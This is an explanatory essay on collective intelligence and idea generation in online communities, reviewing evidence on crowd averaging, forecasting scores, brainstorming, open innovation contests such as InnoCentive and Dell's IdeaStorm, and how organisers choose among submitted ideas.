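# Can online communities be organised to produce new ideas? Methods, and the evidence from prediction and deliberation platforms

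## What is asked of the crowd, and how success is measured

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or judge questions better than its members do separately. It is much older than the internet. Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009), in *Harnessing Crowds*, count families, companies and armies among its examples. Online, an organiser can gather thousands of strangers for a single job at very little cost. Volunteers have written Wikipedia and much of the Linux operating system. Mathematicians solved a research problem together in public in the 2009 Polymath project. Companies post laboratory problems on InnoCentive and pay whoever solves them. Forecasting platforms combine their members' guesses into the probability of an event, such as a war ending or a bill passing.

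These are successes that people noticed. It is harder to say whether organisers can produce such results deliberately. The answer depends on what they ask the crowd to do and what benchmark the crowd has to beat.

### Judging a question and producing an idea

Some questions, such as the weight of an animal or the winner of an election, have an answer that everyone can eventually check. A community judging such a question has to combine its members' many answers into one, and success is measured only by the accuracy of the combined answer.

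Producing ideas is a different task because success usually depends on the best idea rather than the average one. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) point out that most organisations seeking new ideas would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 that are merely good. They treat each idea as a random draw from a range of possible qualities. The expected quality of the best idea then depends on how many ideas people produce, how good the ideas are on average, and how widely their quality varies. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The best of 100 ideas will score about 75 on average. If the standard deviation rises to 15 and the mean stays at 50, the best will score about 88. The group benefits fully from its best idea only if it can recognise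 it, and this ability is the fourth variable in their model.

A crowd whose average prediction of economic growth is accurate has not shown that it can invent anything, and averaging 100 product designs does not produce a design. Malone and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they sort what crowds do into "Create" and "Decide". Many platforms need both. On Threadless, a T-shirt company, anyone can submit and rate designs, and the managers then choose which of the favourites to print.

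### What the crowd has to beat

Aggregation means combining many people's answers into one by a fixed rule. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) compares several such rules, including plurality (take the most common answer), the median (put the answers in order and take the middle one) and the ordinary average. A few absurd answers hardly change the median. But both the median and the average can give inconsistent results when the questions are logically related. In the paper's example, three experts each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but multiplying the first two medians gives only 2,756 billion.

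In a *nominal group*, people work separately and somebody pools their results afterwards. In an *interacting group*, people exchange ideas or estimates while they work. *Structured discussion* follows set rules. Usually everyone answers in private, the members exchange answers and reasons, and then everyone revises in private.

Any claim that a group did well needs a comparison, and three are common. The average member is the easiest to beat. The best member is much harder to beat, and some writers reserve the term "collective intelligence" for groups that do so. For example, *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, requires the group's result to exceed the best that any individual achieves alone. The third comparison is the pooled work of the same people, or the same number of similar people, working separately. It matters most to anyone planning a discussion, because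 three people who talk for ten minutes use thirty minutes of labour, and they might have achieved more by working separately for that time.

In one experiment, whether groups succeeded depended on the measure used. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, had 1,200 people work alone on puzzles in which they assigned students to rooms, satisfying the students' preferences as far as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. Later they gave new puzzles to 196 groups of three, who could chat by text, and to 234 people working alone. The groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen individual. They did slightly worse than the top first-round scorer among three similar people working alone, though the confidence interval for the gap almost reached zero. On the most complex puzzles, the groups finished as fast as the fastest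 individuals. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI models similarly matched or beat their average member on three tasks from human psychology, but not their best member.

"Best member" also has two meanings. Almaatouq and colleagues chose the best member by earlier scores, as a manager might. In other studies, the best member is whoever turned out to be closest, and in a large group that person may only have been lucky.

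### Galton's ox

The best-known case of a crowd judging well comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets and discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, which left 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent.

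Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The average guess, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, was also 1,197 lb. Individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the typical visitor was much further off. But one visitor also guessed 1,197 lb and won, so even in this founding example the average only matched the best individual guess.

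Galton compared the members of this crowd to ordinary voters, though he noted that some were butchers and farmers and highly expert. Perry-Coste (1907) replied in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that people in the cattle business, whose trade included estimating the meat on a living animal, were probably the great majority, but gave no count. Still, the guessers had paid to enter, could win a prize, and were, as Galton put it, "uninfluenced by oratory". An organiser who puts an unfamiliar question to idle passers-by should not expect the same result.

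### Why averaging works, and when it does not

Behind the ox lies a piece of algebra that holds for any set of guesses:

*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses*

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The identity holds because each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between the guess and the group's mean and one between that mean and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everybody, the cross term disappears because differences from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

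If three people guess 40, 55 and 70 when the truth is 60, their average guess is 55, which has a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 400, 25 and 100, which average 175. Their squared distances from the average guess are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 gives 25, the squared error of the average guess.

Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess can never exceed the members' average squared error. This is true whatever the crowd knows, so a platform that clears this baseline, the easiest one, has not shown that its crowd knows anything. The average is not guaranteed to beat the best member. In the example, the person who guessed 55 did exactly as well as the group.

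The social scientist Scott Page, who popularised the identity as the "diversity prediction theorem", described crowd error as average error minus diversity. More diverse guesses do not necessarily make a better crowd, because average error and diversity move together. If the guesses above are replaced with 25, 55 and 85, the variance rises from 150 to 600 and the average squared error from 175 to 625, so the group is still off by 5. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) includes a worse case, in which diversity a little more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Spread helps when people err in different directions, but if everybody guesses 10 too low, the average is also 10 too low.

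Real forecasters often err together. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed 8,650 sets of economic forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast beat every economist in 1.7% of the sets and most of them in 66.8%. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors scattered evenly around the truth, the average beat most members in 99.8% of cases. In the survey's GDP forecasts, the crowd's error tended to be larger when forecasters disagreed more, the opposite of what the slogan about diversity suggests. They conclude that crowd wisdom is probably famous because of selective attention.

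That seems right about the slogan but a little hard on averaging. The 1.7% compares the crowd with whoever was closest each time, and nobody can know in advance who that will be. In a panel of 37, about the usual size for the GDP forecasts, an economist picked at random comes first less than 3% of the time. An average falls in the middle of the panel, so it seldom comes first or does very badly. The 66.8% is the more useful number, and it is a respectable result.

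### Scoring probabilities

Many questions on forecasting platforms have a yes or no answer, and members reply with a probability. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) proposed a way for weather forecasters to measure the error in probability forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

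Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, according to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, so a score near 0.25 is unimpressive. Brier's original version adds the errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which version each one uses.

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that under the Brier score a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. If you believe 80% and say so, you can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If you exaggerate to 100%, you can expect a worse 0.20. If your score were simply the probability you gave to the actual outcome, exaggerating would improve it on average.

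Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in four of the events they give a 75% chance should occur. In a worked example by Stephan Kolassa, 9 of the 12 events forecast at 75% happened, which is exactly the forecast rate, and 3 of the 16 forecast at 25% happened, which is close. But 2 of the 8 events forecast at 0% also happened, though none should have. The 64 forecasts together have a Brier score of about 0.20.

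A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. In Kolassa's example, 30 of the 64 events occurred, so a person who said 47% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would have been useless. Their Brier score would still have been about 0.25, because the score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

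Ideas have no equally clear measure of success, except in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. Girotra and colleagues collected about 20 online ratings for each idea, and asked about 40 consumers whether they would buy a product based on it. Most earlier brainstorming experiments had counted ideas or averaged the grades given by one or two research assistants. Both measures are poor guides when only the best few ideas matter.

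### Can anyone design a crowd?

Malone and colleagues think managers can organise online communities to produce new ideas. From 249 examples of online collective intelligence, they extracted a small set of building blocks, which they call genes. Each gene answers one of four questions about a task: what is to be done (create or decide), who does it (a crowd, or people assigned by someone in authority), why they do it (money, love or glory), and how. The "how" question has the most answers, and they name the conditions in which each one works.

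| How the crowd works | Useful when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The work splits into small pieces that people can do independently | YouTube videos |
| Contest | The same holds, and the sponsor needs only one or a few good solutions | InnoCentive |
| Collaboration | The work does not split that way, and there is a way to manage how the pieces depend on each other | Linux |
| Voting | Everyone must abide by one decision and feel committed to it | Ranking news stories on Digg |
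| Consensus | The group is small or like-minded enough to agree in reasonable time | Edits to a Wikipedia article |
| Averaging | The answer is a number, and the crowd has no shared bias about it | Locating craters in photographs of Mars |
| Prediction market (trading in contracts that pay out if an event happens) | The answer is a number, and some people may know much more than others | Completion dates of Microsoft projects |

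A designer can then compare whole systems block by block. InnoCentive and Threadless both run contests and leave the final choice to managers. Threadless adds a round of public rating, which makes sense for a company that wants to know what the public will buy. The same round on InnoCentive would show a firm's research problems and possible solutions to everyone.

The scheme is useful for laying out the options, but it is thin evidence that design works. The examples came mainly from published reports and the projects' own websites, and some from a paid online request that offered as little as three cents per example, so well-known successes were likely to dominate. The examples include a few failures. The Schaumburg Flyers, a minor-league baseball team near Chicago, let anyone vote on decisions normally left to the coaches and had a very disappointing season; many suspected rival fans of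 voting to sabotage them. An English football club, Ebbsfleet United, ran a similar scheme but let only its owners vote. Limiting votes to people with a stake in the team is a plausible lesson, but it rests on two cases. Malone and colleagues suspect that problems with motivation are the most common cause of failure, but they knew of no systematic studies of motivation. They also concede that their approach "does not guarantee the development of brilliant new ideas". The magazine version, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Collective Intelligence Genome*, opens with the bolder finding that such systems "can be designed and managed to fit specific needs".

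In *Collective intelligence as a change agent*, an essay for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Geoff Mulgan also stresses design, but he has less confidence in the crowd. Mulgan, who then ran the British innovation foundation Nesta, warns that crowds can be foolish, prejudiced and malign, and that brilliant ideas will not emerge from them without "careful design, curation and orchestration".

Ola Tjornbo (2015) raises doubts in *Can Collective Intelligence Produce Social Innovation?*, a chapter about new approaches to social problems that change how a whole system works. Tjornbo argues that collective intelligence comes easily under two conditions. The first is that contributors hardly need to coordinate, as when each supplies a number and a formula combines them. Problems arise when each contribution makes sense only in light of earlier ones, and the publisher Penguin's attempt to have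 the public write a novel together online largely failed. The second condition is that the problem has a definite answer, which people know how to look for and recognise when they see it. Social problems usually meet neither condition. The parties disagree about values, and one side may dismiss the other's knowledge as worthless.

Tjornbo then looked at three well-known platforms. On InnoCentive, 4 of the 138 challenges open at the time counted as possible social innovations. The site was good at matching a problem with an outsider who could solve it, but its forums were nearly silent and it offered little help once a sponsor had accepted a solution. Marcin Jakubowski, a farmer and physicist, founded Open Source Ecology to publish free blueprints for 50 machines that a village could build for itself. The project attracted committed volunteers and produced several prototypes, but by February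 2013 the last of the original volunteers had left the farm, seemingly in part because of how Jakubowski led the project. TED, the conference and video site, brought ideas huge audiences and sometimes money. One talk on protecting the oceans led to a voyage that raised over $15 million.

Tjornbo still concludes that collective intelligence can help to produce social innovation, but that no single platform serves the whole process and all three are weak at putting ideas into practice. The cases don't support much more than that. Tjornbo chose the platforms for their size, funding and press coverage, and compared none of them with what the same people might have done separately. The figure of four challenges out of 138 depends on what sponsors chose to ask, so it doesn't show what solvers could have answered. Tjornbo also acknowledges that most TED talks present the thinking of one person or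 a small team.

Nesta disagrees in its guide for organisers, arguing that complex social problems are the ones that need collective intelligence, because no single organisation has all the knowledge required. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because one of Nesta's examples, a flood map of Jakarta built from residents' reports, meets both of Tjornbo's conditions. Flooding in Jakarta is a complex problem, but each resident reports only the water in their own street, without having to coordinate with others, and anyone nearby can check the report. Another example, vTaiwan, is a consultation process that looks for agreement on policy among people with competing views, and there is no correct answer to check the result against.

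## Recruiting contributors and collecting ideas

When only the best idea counts, an organiser can improve it by collecting more ideas or ideas that vary more in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas will lie on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas therefore adds less than the one before. Widening the spread is more efficient, if an organiser can do it. With 100 ideas and a spread 30% wider, the expected best rises to 1.3 × 2.51 = 3.26 of the original standard deviations, about what 1,000 ideas would give at the original spread.

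This arithmetic treats every idea as an independent draw, but ideas aren't independent when contributors start from the same place or read each other's entries. Suppose half of the variance in quality comes from something all the entries share, such as one obvious approach that may turn out well or badly. The shared half raises or lowers every entry together, so only the other half can put one ahead of the rest. The expected best of 100 then falls to 2.51 × √0.5, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Sixteen independent ideas would do as well, so an organiser who simply counts entries can be badly misled.

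### What groups lose when they brainstorm

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularised brainstorming as a way for groups to have more and better ideas. Its rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve what others suggest, and criticise nothing. In *Applied Imagination* (1957), Osborn claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

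In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone to form a "nominal group", counting any repeated idea once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

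Other researchers repeatedly got the same result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments, of which 18 found that people produced more ideas when working separately. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The evidence on quality was much weaker. In all six studies that added up the quality of every idea, people working separately had the higher total, but that total mostly reflects the number of ideas. Average quality and the number of good ideas showed no consistent pattern.

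Diehl and Stroebe then asked why groups lose ideas. People might slack when the group shares the credit, they might fear looking foolish, or having to wait while someone else speaks might hold them back. In one experiment, the researchers varied the first two causes by telling participants they would be assessed individually or as a group, and by making them more or less worried about being judged. Real groups of four averaged between 35 and 53 ideas, depending on the instructions, while nominal groups averaged between 66 and 102. Slacking and fear of judgement reduced the number of ideas somewhat, but whether people worked together or apart still explained more than 70% of the variation.

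To isolate the effect of waiting, Diehl and Stroebe made some people who were working alone wait for others to finish speaking. Sixty psychology students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat around a table in groups of four, while others sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of lights that showed when one of three other students was talking. In two of the separate-room arrangements, students could speak only when the lights were off.

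| Arrangement | Wait for others to finish? | Hear the others? | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round a table | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Each arrangement had only three groups of four people, so the small differences mean little, but the large one is clear. The students in the third row heard nothing the others said, and nobody in their group could hear them, yet they produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who could speak freely. So neither distraction by other people's ideas nor fear of their reactions can be the main cause. Nor can a lack of speaking time, since the groups round the table talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that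 people can hold only a few unspoken ideas in mind, and don't develop new ones while holding them. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx pursued this explanation in *Production blocking and idea generation* by imposing similar delays on individuals at computer terminals.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the results of brainstorming experiments in a meta-analysis. The productivity loss from brainstorming in groups was greater when the group was larger, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. It was also greater when groups were compared with people working alone rather than with people working silently side by side. Most online communities already avoid the worst of these conditions because their members type, at different times, with nobody watching.

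In electronic brainstorming, everyone can type ideas at once and read the others' ideas on screen, so no one has to wait for a turn. It is less clear whether this makes groups more productive than the same number of people working alone. Stroebe and Diehl, in a later review, concluded that even the best remedies for waiting had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone, and attributed the lasting popularity of group sessions to an illusion that groups are effective. Dennis and Valacich (1993), in *Computer Brainstorms*, found a benefit in larger groups. Twelve people typing together produced more different ideas than twelve working separately, though groups of six showed no such gain. One plausible reason is that twelve people working separately often repeat each other, while a shared list helps people avoid repetition. The finding is encouraging for online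 communities, which are usually far larger, but it concerns the number of ideas and not the quality of the best one.

### Working alone first, then together

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich measured the quality of the best ideas. They asked 44 students on a product design course, all with practice in brainstorming, to invent sports goods or household products for other students. Everyone worked under two arrangements. In one, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called the hybrid, each person worked alone for 10 minutes and then the four worked together for 20.

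Hybrid groups produced about 28 ideas in the half hour and ordinary teams about 12. On a ten-point scale of business value, the average hybrid idea scored 4.79 and the average team idea 4.52. The five highest-rated ideas from each group averaged 6.03 for the hybrids and 5.18 for the teams, a gap about three times as wide. A wider gap among the best ideas is expected when one group produces more ideas and its ideas are slightly better on average. The spread of scores did not differ clearly between the two, so the hybrids' advantage came from the number and average quality of their ideas.

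Osborn advised people to build on each other's ideas. To measure how much groups did this, three judges classified each idea by the kind of product, where or for what activity people would use it, and its main benefit. An idea scored a point for each category it shared with the idea just before it. Teams built on earlier ideas more than hybrid groups did, but the extra building produced neither more nor better ideas, and in one analysis it made them worse.

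An earlier draft of the paper reported the opposite result. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, the draft found that the ordinary team "significantly outperforms" the hybrid at producing the best ideas, given equal time. Terwiesch said then that this made sense, since the most successful creative firms mostly brainstorm in teams. The published version agrees with decades of research on the number of ideas produced, and I expect it is nearer the truth than the draft.

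 A finding that changed direction between drafts still needs repeating by somebody else.

The experiment also had no group whose members worked alone for the full half hour. It suggests that starting alone works better than talking throughout, but it doesn't show whether the 20 minutes of talk were worthwhile. Some patent evidence favours teams. Girotra and colleagues cite Singh and Fleming (2009), who found that collaborating inventors had fewer poor patents and more very good ones than lone inventors. Those collaborations lasted far longer than half an hour, but nobody knows what the same inventors would have patented if each had spent the same time alone.

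### Diverse solvers and able solvers

If spread is worth having, an organiser might recruit for variety and worry less about talent. The best-known argument for this is Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated a problem as a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three step sizes, say 2, 7 and 11. From any starting point, the solver checks the point 2 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 7 and 11, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value of the points where it stops, over all starting points.

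When one solver in a team gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and the team stops only when no member can find an improvement. A team of ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5 on average, while a team of the ten best reached about 92.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and its assumptions do most of the work:

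- No solver ever moves to a worse point.
- No solver reaches the best point from every start.
- At every point short of the best, somebody in the population can find an improvement.
- One type of solver is the ablest on average.

In a very large pool of solvers drawn from this population, with repeats allowed, the top performers will all be copies of the single most able type, so they all get stuck at the same points. A large enough random team will include someone who can improve on any point except the best, so it always reaches the best one.

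The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial because it compares a team of clones with a team that includes everybody the problem needs. She also found that the original statement needed an extra assumption, and argued that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, not of diversity.

Daniel Singer (2019) answered the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* by building teams to be diverse on purpose. These teams did better than random ones, so variety does matter in the simulation. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues, raises a more damaging problem for recruiters. On a circle of random values, a solver who excels on one problem has no particular advantage on the next, so "ability" is mostly a good fit to one set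 of values. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points more similar values, ability carried over between problems, and teams of top performers could beat random ones.

Thompson seems right about the theorem, but a useful point remains. People with the same strengths get stuck in the same places, so adding another of them helps little. This holds only if solvers recognise a better solution as soon as they see it. Chemists can often test whether a compound works, but people collecting ideas for a new product have no such test.

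### Outsiders who answer an open call

Broadcast search means publishing a problem so that unknown outsiders can offer solutions. The British Parliament did this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found the practical solution by building a better clock.

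Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied the modern version at InnoCentive. A client's scientists and InnoCentive's staff write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the prize and what a solution must achieve. Anyone can register and read a summary, but must accept terms on confidentiality and ownership to see the rest. Solvers can't see each other's entries, and clients judge the entries without knowing who sent them.

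The 166 problems in the study came from 26 firms, whose own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. InnoCentive had up to 80,000 registered solvers. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted something, and 59 won. The firms declared 49 problems solved, just under 30%, for prizes averaging about $30,000 per problem. That is a good return, given that some of the problems had remained unsolved after years of work. Solved problems received 16.8 entries on average and unsolved ones 7.0, though easier problems may attract more people.

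Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted entries and got 320 usable replies, 39 from winners. Solvers who placed the problem further outside their own field were more likely to win. Each step on a seven-point scale raised the odds by an estimated 3.3%, a small effect with a wide margin of error. In one case, a firm couldn't explain an odd result in a toxicology programme, and a protein crystallographer solved it with methods routine in crystallography. In another, four people each won with a different way of delivering a food-grade polymer. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

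These outsiders had expertise of their own, since 65% of the respondents had doctorates. They had also chosen problems they thought they could solve, so the finding doesn't support assigning physicists to chemistry problems at random. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that being an outsider stops helping beyond some distance from the problem's field.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also report that women had a 23.4% higher probability of winning than men. This estimate comes from a statistical model of the survey, in which seven of the winners were women. The raw difference is smaller. Of the 113 women who submitted entries, 9 won (8%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (just under 6%). Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that people at the margins of a profession see problems differently, but acknowledge that women may have entered only when they were very confident.

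Most of the winners (72.5%) based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. An open call often works by finding someone who is already familiar with a similar problem. Much of the solution existed before the call, though it is new to the client and may be very valuable.

### Customers and repeat contributors

Customers can supply ideas for products they use. Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, compared ideas from professionals at MAM, a maker of baby products, with ideas from users who entered a contest on the same problem. MAM executives rated all the ideas without knowing who had proposed them. The users' ideas scored higher on novelty and customer benefit and somewhat lower on feasibility, though nearly all the ideas scored fairly well there.

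Users also supplied more of the top-rated ideas for novelty and customer benefit than chance would predict. According to Moulvi (2013), who summarised the study for the research firm PreScouter, professionals proposed only six of the 22 most novel ideas. Parents know a lot about feeding and soothing babies, however, and a jet engine maker should expect less from airline passengers, who know little about engines. The ratings are also only executives' opinions of ideas on paper. Sales would be better evidence, and Rotterdam School of Management reports that at the Japanese retailer Muji, new products from users earned on average five times as much revenue as those from designers after three years. That figure covers only the ideas Muji chose to make.

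A single contest doesn't show whether a community can keep producing ideas. In 2007, Dell launched IdeaStorm, a public suggestion box where people could post ideas, comment and vote. Contributors earned no royalties. IdeaStorm received thousands of suggestions in its first few months, and then activity fell steeply. Roth (2012), in *Crowdsourcing*, cites a draft study by Barry Bayus in which almost 85% of participants posted only one idea and about 5% proposed an idea that Dell implemented.

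Most of the ideas came from the minority who posted repeatedly. *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas over Time* (Bayus, 2013) found that these people were more likely than one-time contributors to propose an idea that Dell implemented, but seldom did so again. After Dell adopted one of their ideas, their later proposals became less varied and more like the adopted one. Commenting on a wide range of other people's ideas partly offset this.

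Each person's early ideas tend to constrain their later ones, an effect psychologists call fixation. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Deng, Brucks and Toubia distinguish this effect from the variety that comes from having many different people. For example, a birdwatcher asked for fitness products might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, which a software engineer would be unlikely to think of. Ten ideas from one person therefore usually cover less ground than one idea from each of ten people.

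Other researchers explain the behaviour of repeat contributors differently. *Ideators' success in innovation tournaments*, a study of nine contests run for large companies, attributes both repeated participation and success to a diversity of skills, whereas earlier work had stressed fixation. *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas Under Consumer Learning*, which also uses IdeaStorm data, finds that people at first overrate their ideas and underestimate what they would cost Dell, so the site is initially overcrowded with weak proposals. As contributors learn to judge value and cost more accurately, those with poor ideas stop posting them. On this account, part of the fall in activity is healthy, and the total number of posts is not enough to tell whether a community is improving or running out of ideas.

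### Paying for ideas and paying for recruits

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Crowdsourcing* describes early results from Bayus's later work on an international contest site. Large prizes attracted more people and more entries, but had no relation to how creative the entries were. Contests with a single large prize tended to produce relatively fewer creative ideas, which Bayus thought was because such prizes excited many amateurs, who sent in uncreative work. If only the best entry matters, the extra poor entries mainly make more work for the judges, so the more important result is that larger prizes didn't seem to make entries more creative.

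An organiser can also pay people to recruit others. In December 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won by finding all ten in under nine hours. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard et al., 2011) describes the team's method. The team promised $2,000 to whoever first reported a balloon's correct location, $1,000 to the person who had invited the finder, $500 to the person who had invited the inviter, and so on, halving each time. The payments for one balloon add up to less than $4,000 however long the chain, so the total for all ten could not exceed the prize.

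If only the finder gets paid, telling a friend creates a competitor. The halving in MIT's scheme solves this problem, because a person in Boston who would never see a balloon in Oregon could still profit by inviting someone who lived there.

A team from Georgia Tech, which promised its winnings to charity, came second with nine balloons, so the payments may not have been decisive. The teams also differed in publicity and contacts, and the reward schemes were not randomly assigned. The contest also tested finding balloons rather than producing ideas. A reported location is right or wrong, and one correct report is enough. Chains of invitations can bring in many people fast, but people tend to invite others like themselves. This matters little for finding balloons if they live in different places, but it matters more if the organiser wants people who think differently from one another.

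### Setting up a call for ideas

The evidence supports inviting different people for different tasks. If a company's specialists are stuck but could recognise a working solution, the company has good reason to publish the problem well beyond its field. A company that wants to know what irritates people about its products should ask those people. If the work rewards a skill that carries over between problems, recruiting for that skill makes more sense than recruiting for variety. Girotra and colleagues found large differences between individuals and suggested screening for the strongest, but they did not test whether the same people would keep performing best.

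The organiser must also decide whether to let contributors see each other's entries, as IdeaStorm did, or hide them, as InnoCentive does. Showing entries can prevent repetition, as in the twelve-person typing groups, but it can also narrow what people think of. The title of a 2021 study by Hofstetter and colleagues, listed in the references of the American Marketing Association's *Crowdsourcing for Marketing Success* (2021), states that seeing the ideas of others harms creativity in open innovation. Telling people to ignore earlier entries may not be enough. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples even after the researchers told them not to, although UNC Kenan-Flagler suggests that such an instruction might work. The organiser can avoid relying on willpower by collecting a first round in private, then opening the entries so that people can comment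 on and combine ideas in a second round.

Near-duplicates are an early sign of trouble, but they need careful counting because software that scores text similarity can reflect wording more than meaning. Deng and colleagues give the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit, but whose ideas scored only 0.37, where 1 means identical. Two AI-written ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71. Sorting entries by the need they meet and the kind of solution they offer, much as Girotra's judges did, is slower but compares the ideas themselves. If another hundred entries add hardly any new combinations, the organiser needs different people or a different question.

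It is harder to interpret a community where a few people post most of the entries, since at IdeaStorm those people also supplied most of the good ideas. Bayus suggests comparing the number of people who post in a given period with the number posting for the first time. If the two are nearly equal, newcomers aren't coming back. If hardly anyone is new, the community depends on regulars whose ideas may be narrowing. Roth notes that Dell also ran "Storm Sessions", short calls for ideas on a specific topic, which Bayus thought might help regulars move away from their earlier successes.

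When later entries keep sharing features with early ones, contributors may be copying, though some resemblance is inevitable because many people think of the same obvious ideas. An organiser can test for copying by hiding existing entries from a random half of newcomers until they have posted. If newcomers who saw the earlier entries post ideas much more similar to them than the other half do, displaying entries is reducing the variety of ideas.

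## Choosing among the ideas

The organiser of a contest with a thousand entries has to read them all, and a good idea is lost if nobody recognises it. Suppose judges score every idea, the organiser picks the one with the highest score, and both scores and true quality follow bell curves. Measured in standard deviations above the mean, the expected quality of the chosen idea is then the expected quality of the best idea in the pool multiplied by the correlation between scores and quality (1 for perfect judges, 0 for judges who score at random). With 100 ideas, the expected quality of the best is 2.5, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected quality of the choice to 1.25. Perfect judges would achieve that with about six ideas. Collecting 1,000 ideas would raise the expected quality of the choice to 1.6, as would keeping the original 100 and improving the correlation to 0.65.

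### What people pick when asked for the best

Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, asked students in Amsterdam to suggest improvements to psychology teaching and then pick the four best suggestions. The first experiment, which also appeared as Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe's *Productivity is not enough* (2006), compared interacting groups of three with nominal groups of the same size. As usual, the nominal groups produced more ideas, 57 against 27. A trained rater scored 13 of their ideas above average for both originality and feasibility, compared with four from the interacting groups.

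That advantage disappeared when the students chose their favourite ideas. On a five-point scale of originality, the nominal groups' ideas averaged 1.56 and their favourites 1.50, while the interacting groups' ideas averaged 1.40 and their favourites 1.55. Feasibility hardly changed either, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Groups with more good ideas did not choose better ones, though the students were pleased with their choices. The nominal groups were at a disadvantage in choosing because each member saw only their own list.

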